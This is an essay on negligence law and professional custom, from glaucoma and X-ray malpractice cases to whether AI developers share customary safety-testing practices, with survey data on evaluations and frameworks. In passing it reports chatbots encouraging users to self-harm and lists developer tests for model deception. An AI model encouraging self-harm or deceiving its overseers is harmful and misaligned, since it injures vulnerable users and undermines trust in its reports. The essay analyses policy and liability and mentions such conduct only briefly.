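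Hand's court did not need that remark to decide its case, because some tugs did carry radios. In *Helling*, nobody disputed that the whole specialty left out the test for patients of this age, so the case does establish, at least in Washington, that a court can overrule a universal custom. Ophthalmologists had also adopted the custom deliberately, having decided that the disease was too rare among younger patients to justify routine testing.

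Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uncomfortable with the word "negligent". He thought it illogical for judges without medical training to say that specialists who took all the usual precautions had been careless. In his view, the court was choosing which of two blameless parties should bear the loss, which came close to strict liability (liability without fault).

### One case in 25,000

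The standard criticism of *Helling* is that the court considered the cost of the test but not the consequences of its errors. The majority wrote that the test involved no judgement and would detect glaucoma without doubt. Utter contradicted this in his opinion, noting that high pressure "requires other tests" to confirm or rule out the disease.

Many people with high eye pressure do not have glaucoma. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Glaucoma screening* (1996) put the share of the general population with high pressure at 7 to 13%, rising with age. *New perspectives on glaucoma screening* (1981) estimated that only about one in ten people with high pressure had the disease, and recommended screening with the pressure test only alongside a visual field test. According to *Importance of population-based studies in clinical practice* (2011), eye pressure alone also has very poor sensitivity,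 so it misses many people who have the disease.

Suppose ophthalmologists tested 25,000 patients under 40. On Carey's figure, one would have glaucoma. If 4% had high eye pressure, well below the rate for the general population, 1,000 people would need further tests. If each pressure test cost $10 and each follow-up $100, both invented prices, the programme would cost $350,000. If the pressure test caught only half of real cases, it would cost $700,000 per case found. The doctors would also have to repeat the test, because a patient with healthy eyes at 25 can have glaucoma at 32.

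Under Hand's formula, routine testing is worthwhile only if saving one person's sight is worth more than $700,000. A jury might well think it is. But the court never did the calculation, and "relatively inexpensive" describes the price of a single test rather than the total spent on testing to find one patient.

The result is defensible if the duty covers only patients like Helling, who was nearsighted and had seen these doctors nine times about her eyes in the five years before they tested her. Ophthalmologists would then have far fewer people to test, and the disease is probably more common among those patients. But the court wrote more broadly about protecting "patients under 40".

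Five years after *Helling*, the Supreme Court of Washington considered a borderline pressure reading in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979). The patient was a 54-year-old woman. Her doctor looked at her optic nerves without dilating her pupils, saw nothing wrong and told her that everything was all right. After two years and twelve more visits, the clinic diagnosed glaucoma, and she became functionally blind. The court held that a jury could find the doctor negligent for not going on to two other simple tests. That may well be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the court's own statement in *Helling* that the pressure test involves no judgement.

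In 1975 the legislature tried to undo *Helling*. The original bill would have tied the standard to the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the final text referred to the skill, care and learning they "possessed". The majority in *Gates* relied on that change to hold that *Helling* survived, because ophthalmologists possessed the skill to give the tests whether or not they gave them. Justice Dolliver dissented, pointing to a committee report that described the bill as a response to *Helling*.

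*The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law* reports that most other courts have not adopted the approach in *Helling*, though they do weigh costs and benefits less formally. Whether to screen is also unsettled in medicine. KevinMD's *Open angle glaucoma to screen or not to screen* (2022) reports that the Task Force still found too little evidence that year to weigh the benefits of screening adults for glaucoma against the harms. The article argues that Black and Hispanic patients, who have higher rates of glaucoma, should be screened.

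### A skipped evaluation

A plaintiff could describe a set of biology questions for an AI model much as the court described the pressure test: the questions are cheap to run and harm nobody, and the danger is rare but irreversible. But a high score, like high eye pressure, does not prove that the danger is present, because the model may know the answers and still be unable to help a novice do anything dangerous. To find out, the developer may need to run an uplift trial, and may have to delay the release until it is finished. A low score may also be wrong if the testers did not draw out the model's full ability.

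The burden of an evaluation therefore includes the follow-up work and delays it causes when the model turns out to be safe. A developer should be able to present evidence of that burden. It would be in a weaker position than the ophthalmologists, though, because they could say how rare the disease was (one in 25,000), and nobody has a comparable figure for dangerous models.

The size of the harm also matters, because a missed case of glaucoma blinds one person, while a missed ability in a widely used model could injure thousands. That difference can justify accepting far more false alarms in AI testing than an eye clinic should. Plaintiffs who rely on *Helling* would do better to argue this than to repeat that the test is simple.

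### How far American courts have moved

Other states have moved away from custom more quietly than Washington did. Peters (2002), in *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law*, counted eleven states and the District of Columbia whose courts had expressly refused to equate reasonable care with customary practice. Nine more states used a "reasonable physician" test without discussing the issue. Under that test, jurors decide what a reasonable doctor would have done and can consider custom as evidence. In 2024, Peters cited a survey in which most states' model jury instructions used this kind of language. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, find such language in the instructions of every American jurisdiction.

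In *Customary Corruption* (*William and Mary Law Review*, 2025), Satz and Vertinsky came to a different conclusion. They hand-coded court decisions and statutes and found that custom still plays a critical role in most states, and in many cases a decisive one.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A judge can tell jurors to ask what a reasonable doctor would do, but if the experts testify only about what doctors usually do, the jurors have little else to go on. Conversely, Peters describes courts that officially follow custom but let experts testify that treatment was "acceptable" without any evidence that it was common. States are not always consistent. Peters listed Wisconsin in 2002 among the states that had abandoned custom, and in 2024 quoted a 2017 Wisconsin case in which customary care did not have to be "scientifically tested or proven effective". Counting states by the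 wording of their rules probably overstates how much has changed in the courtroom.

Medical evidence gives good reason to distrust custom. Peters points out that surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies for decades while confident oncologists prevented the trials that would have shown the operation was worthless. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of tight glucose control in diabetes, only one in four patients got the recommended number of tests each year. Doctors who own a laboratory or an X-ray facility order its services far more often than other doctors.

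Satz and Vertinsky are most concerned about drug companies, which influence medical education, research and regulation to sell more of their products. If doctors then prescribe a drug too freely, that becomes the custom, which protects them in court. Satz and Vertinsky want courts to stop treating custom as decisive for prescribing. Commercial influence is more direct in AI, because a developer decides its own testing practice and profits from an early release, while a drug company has to persuade thousands of doctors to change their habits.

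The case for custom also depended on jurors being incompetent, and Peters finds little support for that. In studies that compared verdicts with the opinions of independent doctors, patients won only about half the cases that the doctors thought they should have won. In the weakest cases, juries disagreed with the reviewing doctors 10 to 20% of the time, less often than reviewing doctors disagree with each other. Jurors who are unsure seem to find for the doctor.

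Jurors' caution in malpractice cases is reassuring, but it may not carry over to AI. Peters suggests that doctors benefit from public suspicion of patients who sue them. Nobody knows whether jurors would be as suspicious of someone suing a large AI company.

### Competent instead of customary

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, the private body of lawyers, judges and scholars that writes the restatements, approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5 holds doctors to the skill and care that similar doctors would consider "competent" in a similar situation.

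Doctors may regard a common practice as incompetent. For example, most may know that they should test diabetic patients more often than they do. Under a pure custom rule, a doctor who tests too rarely is not liable, because other doctors do the same. Under section 5 of the restatement, a patient can win with an expert who testifies that competent doctors consider such infrequent testing inadequate. In one of the restatement's examples, a patient successfully challenges an obsolete custom.

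The drafters argued about how much weight custom should keep. An early version gave custom a presumptive role in setting the standard. The strongest objections came from plaintiffs' lawyers, who thought it gave custom too much weight, although Peters had expected defence lawyers to complain that it abandoned custom. The drafters removed the presumption and kept statements that prevailing practices are usually competent.

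Section 5 still lets the medical profession define competent care. Jurors can reject a common practice unless doctors agree that it is competent. *Helling* would probably be decided the other way under this rule, because every expert accepted that a competent ophthalmologist did not routinely test patients under 40. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) describes the change as a shift away from strict reliance on custom, but warns doctors that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

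Applied to AI, the same idea would let an injured person cite developers' own opinions as evidence that their usual practice was inadequate. If safety researchers at several companies had written that a certain evaluation was necessary, showing that none of the companies ran it would not help a developer much.

### The dispute over practice guidelines

Medical bodies also publish guidelines on how to treat particular conditions. Under section 6(b) of the restatement, a doctor who followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can use that fact to rebut the patient's claim, and a jury can find from it alone that the doctor met an acceptable standard. But a patient who shows that the doctor departed from a guideline still needs an expert.

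Hall (2026), one of the restatement's drafters, gives an example in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*. The Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years for women at ordinary risk of breast cancer. A doctor follows this advice, and a patient learns that she has advanced cancer 20 months after her last mammogram. Her expert testifies that the doctor should have tested her every year. Under section 6(b), the guideline alone is enough for the doctor to get the case to a jury. If the patient instead has no expert and relies on the American Cancer Society's recommendation of yearly mammograms, she loses before the case reaches a jury.

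Hall defends the difference by pointing to the burden of proof. Several treatments may be acceptable for the same condition, and a doctor needs to have followed only one of them. A doctor can therefore use a single good guideline to show that the care was reasonable, but a patient has to show that the doctor followed none of the acceptable treatments, which one guideline isn't enough to prove. Guidelines also often describe ideal care, whereas the law requires only competent care.

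Stewart and Peck, who represent plaintiffs and advised on the restatement, think the rule is unfair and that no case supports it. The patient's lawyer can't cross-examine the people who wrote a guideline, because they are not in court. There are also many guidelines to choose from, and some of them conflict. Stewart and Peck cite one count of nearly 3,000, from more than 350 organisations. They believe that some guidelines were written to protect doctors from lawsuits. They call section 6(b) a "safe harbor", a rule that protects people from liability if they follow a named standard.

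Hall answers that this exaggerates the rule, because a patient can still attack a guideline with her own expert and the jury can still reject it. He also points out that the expert witnesses that Stewart and Peck prefer have their own biases, since a party's lawyer picks them. An independent committee that has reviewed the evidence may know more about professional opinion than one doctor speaking from experience. Hall concedes that the rule rests more on general principles than on a large body of cases.

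Hall's logic is sound only if the guideline is trustworthy, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is. Both sides discuss *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), in which a federal appeals court refused to rely on guidelines from two pathology organisations because the guidelines had moved from science to protecting the organisations' members in litigation. The Task Force is a much better example for Hall, because its members must have no substantial conflicts of interest and its recommendations often disappoint people who sell tests.

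An AI guideline written by developers would be more like the one in *Adams*. A developer could fairly cite an independent body's guideline as evidence that it had chosen one of several acceptable ways to test a model. It should get much less credit for following a guideline that its own staff helped to write, unless outsiders had checked that the tests work.

### Is AI engineering a profession?

Simon defends the custom rule for doctors by pointing to how closely the profession regulates itself. By Simon's account, American doctors spend 10 to 14 years in education after high school and must pass a three-part examination to get a licence. They must continue studying to keep the licence, and state medical boards investigate complaints and can revoke it.

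AI developers have almost none of this. Anyone a company hires can train or test a frontier model. Many share some training in machine learning, but no required course or exam covers safety evaluations. Testers may come from fields as different as biology and computer security. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, publishes a code of ethics, but a member who breaks it can lose little more than membership. A company can fire a careless engineer, but that engineer can then do the same job for a competitor.

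Doctors and AI engineers differ most in whom they serve. A doctor owes a duty to the patient, who is also the person most likely to suffer from a mistake. An AI engineer owes duties mainly to an employer, whose customers may not be the people at risk. The injured hospital patient, for example, never dealt with the engineers who tested the model. Courts trusted doctors because they expected doctors to care about the patient in front of them, but an AI developer has no such relationship with the people its model might harm.

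Developers are also companies, while the custom rule developed around individual practitioners. Blood banks are a closer comparison because they are organisations that test a product for rare dangers before other people use it. Several of the decisions that Peters lists as rejecting custom concerned blood banks. In a case brought by a woman who caught HIV from a transfusion in 1983, Colorado's highest court presumed that the blood-banking profession's standard was reasonable but let her try to prove that the standard itself was deficient. That seems about as much deference as an AI developer could hope for, since blood banks had the support of a medical profession.

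### Malpractice law without a licence

In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Bryan Choi argued that courts should apply malpractice law to software developers even though they lack the usual marks of a profession. Complex software always contains errors, and experts disagree about how much testing is enough, so jurors have no clear idea of what reasonable care requires. Under a customary standard, developers could choose among several accepted methods but would still have to meet a minimum level of competence.

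Choi was more hesitant in *AI Malpractice* (2024), which explained that the customary standard suits services that are essential and dangerous and for which nobody can define a uniform duty of care. Society needs surgeons, for example, and would lose a great deal if lawsuits drove them away. Choi doubted that AI work had become essential in the same way. That doubt is harder to hold now that far more people and businesses rely on AI.

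Choi's argument from uncertainty is a good reason not to punish a developer for choosing one serious testing method over another, but a much weaker reason to excuse a developer for not testing at all. Experts can disagree about the best biology evaluation and still agree that a developer should run one. The *Bolitho* approach would handle both situations by letting a developer rely on a responsible body of expert opinion, while requiring the experts to justify that opinion.

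Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes making AI engineering a profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, which they would get by completing standard training and proving their competence. They would then have to follow technical and ethical guidelines, and those who fell below the minimum standard of care could lose the right to practise. Sharma cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for COVID-19, some of them built, tested and deployed within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors, which would be malpractice under Sharma's proposal, and judged none of the tools ready for patients, but hospitals were already using some of them.

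Sharma argues that engineers either don't know how to build better systems or have employers who tell them not to. Training could help with the first problem and a licence with the second. An engineer who risked losing a licence would have a strong reason to refuse to approve a model that hadn't been properly tested, and the company could not replace that engineer with someone unlicensed.

The proposal has practical difficulties. Examiners would have to decide which evaluations a competent engineer should know while researchers are still finding out which ones work. Many of the people qualified to write the exam would work for the developers. Hundreds of people may contribute to one model, so it could be hard to say whose licence is at stake when a test is missing.

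A legislature that licensed AI engineers would also have to decide whether to give them a doctor's legal privilege of being judged by the profession's own customs. Sharma treats malpractice as a threat to careless engineers, but a professional standard also protects anyone who follows it. That may be a fair exchange for a firm that buys an AI product and relies on a licensed engineer's judgement, but a stranger whom the model injures would lose the right to argue that the whole profession had tested too little.

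## How legal risk changes the custom it relies on

People who expect a court to judge them by common practice may change what they do, and so change common practice. A legal rule based on custom can therefore make custom more or less cautious, even if nobody learns anything new about which precautions work.

### Doctrinal feedback

Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, explained how legal risk can raise the customary level of care, using the example of a doctor who examines a swollen lymph node. After a physical examination and X-rays, she is nearly certain that it is only infected, but she orders an ultrasound because a jury might blame her if it turned out to be cancer. If enough doctors do the same, the ultrasound becomes common practice, and courts that define reasonable care by common practice start to expect it. A doctor who wants a margin of safety must then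 order a biopsy as well. Gibson calls this process "doctrinal feedback".

The length of AI testing could grow in the same way. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, most developers test each model for four weeks, long enough to find everything that testing can find. Each release still has a 2% chance of causing a $200 million injury and a lawsuit. Each week of testing after the fourth costs $1 million.

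Nobody knows how much testing a jury will demand. A developer that matches its rivals has a 40% chance of losing the lawsuit. The chance is 70% if it tests for a week less than they do, 10% if it tests for a week more, and almost nothing if it tests for two weeks more. Adding the extra testing to the expected damages gives the cost of each choice:

| Weeks of testing | Expected cost when rivals test for four weeks | Expected cost when rivals test for five weeks |
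|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.6 million | $2.8 million |
| 5 | $1.4 million | $2.6 million |
| 6 | $2.0 million | $2.4 million |

When its rivals test for four weeks, a developer does best by testing for five. The rivals reason the same way and move to five. At the next trial, witnesses truthfully testify that five weeks is normal, and a developer that still tests for four looks careless. Five weeks no longer gives any margin, so the cheapest choice is now six. Each developer then spends $2 million per release on testing that finds nothing, although no jury decided that this testing was necessary.

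### When the loop works

The loop occurs only if the rule is unclear and liability is expensive compared with the extra precaution. If a statute said that four weeks of testing was always enough, nobody would pay for a fifth. Gibson relies here on John Calfee and Richard Craswell, who showed that people do more than an unclear rule requires when the extra care is cheap and they may be punished even if they comply.

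Doctors fit this description well. They overestimate their chance of being sued by a factor of three, and insurance usually pays for the extra tests, which the doctor often profits from. In one survey of six specialties, more than nine in ten doctors said they sometimes or often practised defensive medicine, which is care given mainly to avoid lawsuits. Such surveys may exaggerate, because doctors have a political interest in blaming lawsuits, but Gibson cites other kinds of study that also found the effect.

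For legal risk to change custom, courts must also defer to practice. Gibson compares an ordinary speed limit with an imaginary one that adjusts to the average speed of the past day's traffic. If drivers fear unreliable police radar and stay a little below the adjustable limit, it keeps falling. An ordinary limit of 55 stays at 55 whatever they do. Most negligence law falls between the two. In the AI example, suppose jurors also hear good evidence that a fifth week of testing finds nothing, so a developer that tests for five weeks has only a 20% chance of losing even after five becomes normal. A sixth week would cost the developer $1 million and save it at most $800,000 in damages, so it doesn't add one.

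Finally, courts must be able to find out what people do, and they can get this wrong even in medicine. Gibson cites a later study indicating that, contrary to the testimony in *Helling v. Carey*, many ophthalmologists had been screening younger patients for glaucoma. Developers' testing is harder to observe than doctors', and an extra week of testing can't raise the standard for other companies if nobody outside the developer knows about it.

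Epstein and Posner defend custom on the grounds that people who deal with each other will find efficient precautions. Gibson uses feedback to criticise this defence. Custom matters most where the law is vague, but vague law also makes people overcautious. The criticism is persuasive for medicine, where patients seldom pay the full price of a test, but less so for AI, because developers pay for their own delays. They are therefore more likely to add cheap tests that look good in court, such as another public set of biology questions, than another month of uplift trials.

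More caution than the law requires isn't always wasteful. If developers' usual testing gives strangers too little protection, some pressure to do more would help. But the loop encourages developers to do whatever would impress a jury, which may not be what finds dangerous models.

### X-rays for the surgeon's protection

In less than thirty years, the medical X-ray went from a new invention to something a doctor could be negligent for leaving out, partly because doctors wanted to protect themselves. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays in 1895. By October 1896, *Progress in Surgery*, an article in the journal *The Hospital*, had reported a suggestion by the surgeon W. W. Keen. If a patient might sue, the surgeon could set the broken bone and then X-ray it through the dressings, because the picture might be useful in court.

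Injured patients could also use X-rays as evidence. Legal History Blog (2013) describes Daniel Goldberg's research on *Smith v. Grant*, an 1896 American malpractice case that helped establish this use. *The Errors of Radiography* (1900) complained that "litigious patients and shyster lawyers" had quickly taken up the new method, while surgeons were somewhat dismayed to see the state of fractures they thought they had set well.

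At first the surgical profession did not think every fracture needed an X-ray. White (1900), in *Report of the Committee of the American Surgical Association*, concluded that using X-rays routinely had too little definite advantage to justify teaching the practice. Even in competent hands, a plate could miss a real fracture or appear to show one that did not exist. The association adopted the report's conclusions unanimously. Another early paper, *Errors Caused by the False Interpretation of the Röntgen Rays*, left it to lawyers to say whether a court could censure a surgeon for not using the rays.

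Courts were already accepting X-rays as evidence. In *Miller v. Mintun* (1904), an Arkansas case about a badly set ankle, the court allowed them as long as the jury was warned they were not infallible. Advice to doctors became more defensive. *The Diagnosis and Treatment of Fractures* (1907) suggested that doctors in small towns buy X-ray equipment together "for mutual protection", because more than one doctor without an X-ray had failed to convince a court that he had used reasonable skill. Hurwitz and Lu quote similar advice that surgeons should X-ray difficult cases, even if "chiefly with the view to" their own protection.

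Doctors then risked being held liable if they didn't take an X-ray. In *Polionos v. Benner* (1914), an iron radiator had fallen on a boy's leg, and a surgeon misdiagnosed the injury by feel. An Illinois court upheld a $200 verdict against the surgeon because most of the evidence suggested that a reliable diagnosis needed an X-ray.

Nine years later, the Supreme Court of Kansas decided *James v. Grigsby* (1923). A man with a broken thigh bone had spent almost four weeks in a hospital with an X-ray machine within twenty feet of his ward. The jury found that he had asked for an X-ray and his doctor had refused. Later X-rays showed the broken ends overlapping by more than an inch. The court concluded from the medical evidence that doctors had used X-rays for fractures "so long and so generally" that it was negligent not to take one when a machine was available.

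In *Whitson v. Hillis* (1927), a North Dakota doctor had missed a fracture near a patient's ankle and treated him for about two months for another fracture that did not exist. The court held that jurors knew enough about X-rays to find the doctor negligent for not using one, even without expert testimony, unless he could explain why it had been unnecessary.

The law probably did less to make X-rays standard practice than Hurwitz and Lu suggest when they write that this happened "if only because of their powerful evidentiary value". Howell (2016), in *Early Clinical Use of the X-Ray*, sampled 400 patient records for each of four years at the Pennsylvania Hospital, which had bought a machine in 1897. The hospital X-rayed 8.7% of its fracture patients in 1900, half in 1909, all of them in 1920 and 85.7% in 1925. The samples contained few fractures, so the percentages are rough, but the increase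 is clear.

Howell attributes it to changes inside the hospital. In 1912 a doctor named David Bowen took charge of the machine, made X-ray work his career and kept a share of the fees from paying patients. The hospital also introduced standard record forms, which made a missing test obvious. In the early years, patients waited an average of 10 or 12 days for an X-ray, too long for the picture to guide their first treatment. Howell thinks the doctors simply wanted to see what the fracture looked like. Keen had recommended X-raying bones after they were set, for use in court, but Howell offers no evidence that the hospital's doctors had this in mind.

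The loop can work even when people have different motives. Some doctors may have wanted protection from lawsuits and others fees or better diagnoses, but their combined practice raised the standard for the rest. Unlike the unnecessary ultrasound, the X-ray turned out to be worth requiring.

### Why a developer might test less

An X-ray could also help the patient sue the surgeon who ordered it. *Legal Phase of X-Rays* (1915) reports a warning from N. C. Morse, of Iowa, that pictures often showed considerable deformity even when the patient had recovered well.

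A safety evaluation creates a similar problem for a developer. If the test finds a worrying ability and the developer releases the model anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury the result. A developer that never ran the test can say it didn't know about the ability. That defence is weak if its rivals run the test, but stronger if they all avoid it.

Written promises carry a similar risk. Suppose one developer promises five weeks of testing and does four, while another promises nothing and does three. The first was more careful, but only the first has to explain a broken promise to a jury. A cautious lawyer might advise both to promise as little as possible. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to have written frameworks, but they can still word them vaguely.

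Some developers are nevertheless writing more down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing certain large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and described its list as initial guidelines that it expected to change. This wording may be an honest description of a new method, but it would also make it hard for a plaintiff to prove that OpenAI had broken a commitment.

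Competition can also make it profitable to copy the rival with the least demanding testing. Suppose, in the earlier hypothetical, a competitor is about to launch a similar model, so each week of delay costs the developer $3 million in lost sales. If the developer cuts its testing from four weeks to three, the chance of an accident rises from 2% to 2.5%, and its chance of losing the resulting lawsuit rises from 40% to 70%. Its expected damages rise from $1.6 million to $3.5 million, but it gains $3 million in sales by releasing a week earlier, so it is $1.1 million better off.

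If the developer's rivals follow, three weeks becomes normal and its chance of losing falls back to 40%. Its expected damages are then only $2 million, although the expected harm from each release has risen from $4 million to $5 million.

Gibson mentions this downward loop but thinks it unlikely in medicine, where doctors usually gain from doing more. Frontier developers, however, often gain from finishing sooner. Their main legal restraint is that a jury may reject the whole industry's practice, as Hand said in *The T.J. Hooper*. A jury could do this more easily if at least one developer still tested for four weeks. If costs lead developers to cut thorough testing while fear of lawsuits leads them to add cheap tests, system cards could list more tests even as developers spend less time on the difficult ones.

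### The cost of using a better test

A developer may also keep an outdated test because it is easy to defend. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that courts discourage innovation when they judge people by custom and conventional technology. They write that this "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators", meaning people who stick with existing technology.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of new models have an ability that will cause $100 million of harm if the developer misses it. The usual test misses one in five of these models, so the expected harm is $1 million per release. A new test costs the same but misses only one in ten, which cuts the expected harm to $500,000. If following custom is a complete defence and departing from it guarantees liability, a developer who uses the usual test pays nothing for the harm, while one who uses the new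 test can expect to pay $500,000 per release. Developers would therefore save money by keeping the worse test.

Some early users of X-rays had a similar problem. In *Henslin v. Wheaton*, a Minnesota patient sued over the use of X-rays to look for an object in his lungs. The court held that a doctor who used X-rays this way had to show only ordinary care, but could not have that care judged, as it usually would be, by the opinions of his own school of medicine.

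The argument is weaker where custom is only evidence, as it is in most American negligence cases. In the example, the new test halves the expected harm, so the innovator pays less in damages on average as long as its chance of losing in court is less than double that of a developer with the usual test. The innovator could also use good data on the two tests to show the jury that departing from custom had not increased the risk. But it would need to collect the data before the accident, which may be difficult for a test that nobody else has used.

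Gibson also points out that juries hear only about innovations that end in injury, so the law does little to discourage an extra precaution that harms nobody. A developer can usually run the new test alongside the old one and keep the defence that it followed common practice. The law is therefore most likely to hold back innovation when the old test is so slow or expensive that nobody wants to run both. Developers may then keep running the old test long after their own researchers have stopped trusting it.

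### Clauses about competitors

A developer can plan for a less careful rival. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge it publicly. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

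In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The rewrite could change or remove the clause.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can get the same help from an unprotected model, one company's safeguards prevent much less harm, and they may annoy some honest customers into switching to the less careful company. But it is hard to judge how much harm the safeguards still prevent, and the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet each time a company uses the clause. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards used to stop 100 crimes a year, and 90 of those criminals would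 now use the rival's model. OpenAI might decide that allowing the remaining ten crimes would not meaningfully increase overall risk. If it then relaxes its safeguards, a third company with the same clause has two weakly protected competitors, and its own safeguards may prevent only three crimes.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this decline, because two companies that both honor it can't keep lowering their safeguards below each other's. But it lets a single careless company determine how far the others may lower theirs. If several of them drop to just above that company's level, the careless company will look almost normal in court, because an injured patient who sues it will have trouble finding a competitor that did much better.

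The clause could also help a company that relaxed its safeguards under it, because the company could argue that it was still following its own framework, as Senate Bill 53 requires. In a negligence suit, however, the public acknowledgement could count against the company, because it would show that the company had once thought stronger safeguards necessary and had been able to provide them.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. If every frontier developer met a common minimum, OpenAI would have much less reason to use the clause. But that would have to include the least careful developer, which has the most to gain by refusing.

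## Whether AI developers have a custom of safety testing

A developer or plaintiff who relies on common practice in court must first prove that the practice exists. As in *Trimarco v. Klein*, which concerned a shattered bathtub door, the practice must be widespread, reasonably settled and known in the trade. It must also address the danger that caused the injury. A custom of testing for biological misuse would not help a patient who was injured because malicious software shut down a hospital.

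AI developers meet these requirements for a few broad practices, such as running some test for biological misuse, but mostly not for more specific ones.

### How many developers run the tests

The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July. The institute is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from system cards and other public documents. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. A court would have little use for the grades, but the experts worked from tables of what each company had reported about its flagship model:

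| Practice reported for the flagship model | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Tests for biological and chemical misuse | 5 |
| Tests for cyberattack ability | 5 |
| Tests for deception or similar behaviour | 5 |
| Tests of the ability to automate AI research | 4 |
| Testing by outsiders before release | 4 |
| Uplift trial with human participants | 0 |
| Independent review of the company's own evaluations | 0 |

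Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reported the first five practices, and xAI reported the first three. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral reported none. Z.ai did publish its model's score on CyberGym, a public test of how well models find vulnerabilities in real software, but only to show how capable the model was.

These are counts of disclosures. A company may have run tests that it never mentioned, although undisclosed tests can do little to establish a custom. The institute also could not check the tests that companies did mention. Three of the four companies that reported nothing are Chinese, and the institute points out that Chinese firms face different expectations about voluntary commitments.

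Five out of nine is a majority, so a plaintiff could fairly argue that developers commonly test for biological misuse and cyberattacks. A defendant could answer that four exceptions out of nine are too many for the testing to be called common.

Uplift trials, for example, looked as if they might become customary but then lapsed. Anthropic ran them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7, where it relied on red-teaming, long tasks and knowledge tests. Google's latest system card does not report one, although an outside laboratory had earlier run a trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. A plaintiff who argued in June 2026 that careful developers run an uplift trial on every flagship model would have found no company that had done so for its latest one.

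The tests also leave out some of the harms people are suing over. None of the index's categories of dangerous ability covers a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm, and one of the experts criticised the companies' definition of danger as too narrow. A long record of biology testing would be almost irrelevant in a lawsuit over self-harm.

Testing is less common among companies that build AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 agents, only four of which had their own system cards. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluations. Many builders may be relying on tests of the underlying model. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, objects that an agent's planning, tools and memory also affect how safely it behaves.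 But a builder that skipped its own tests could truthfully say that most other builders had published no tests of their agents.

### Promises and practice

Safety frameworks seem to show more agreement. METR's latest comparison, from December 2025, examined twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve described safeguards for releasing a model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave them for halting development. Nine addressed when to run evaluations, but only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, eleven covered cyberattacks or malware, and six covered automated AI research.

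The agreement looks strong partly because METR compared only companies that had published a framework. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral still had none in mid-2026. Including them lowers the share of companies that set thresholds from nine out of twelve to nine out of sixteen.

A custom consists of what developers do, which does not always match what they promise in their safety frameworks. Two companies did more than METR's comparison of those frameworks would suggest. METR did not list xAI among the companies that committed to drawing out a model's full abilities, yet xAI reported testing Grok 4.1 with its safeguards removed. Meta's framework at the time covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but Meta later tested whether its Muse Spark model could speed up AI research.

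*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as "an ideal to measure against", so these scores do not mean that developers fall far short of their own customs. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored whether a company had made a commitment, without judging how good it was, and they warn that companies may not follow their written commitments.

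A company that adopted the best version of every commitment made by any of the twelve would score 54%. If the companies all promised much the same things, the median score would be close to that, but it is only a third as high. The gap is widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the combined best score is 75% and the median is 20%. These gaps show that the companies have not settled on a common way of doing things, but they don't prove that the rest are careless, because one unusually thorough company can raise the combined score.

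The wording of the frameworks makes a custom even harder to prove. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A witness could testify that these companies all reserve the right to pause, but could say very little about when they would do it.

### Test, method, threshold and response

The statement that developers test for biological misuse could refer to four different customs. Developers might customarily run some test of this kind, use a certain method, treat a certain result as dangerous, or do a certain thing when they get that result. The five companies that reported biology tests to the public clearly share only the first:

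| Model | Some of the biology tests | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Red-teaming by eleven experts; long virology tasks | Could not rule out the lower threshold, so it required strong safeguards; below the higher one |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 350 unpublished virology questions; laboratory troubleshooting, compared with PhD scientists | "High", but below "Critical" |
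| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multiple-choice and open questions; expert scenarios, compared with using the web | Below its first threshold |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Laboratory troubleshooting; scientific tasks for AI agents | "High" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Questions on biology, laboratory protocols and cloning | No risk level reported |

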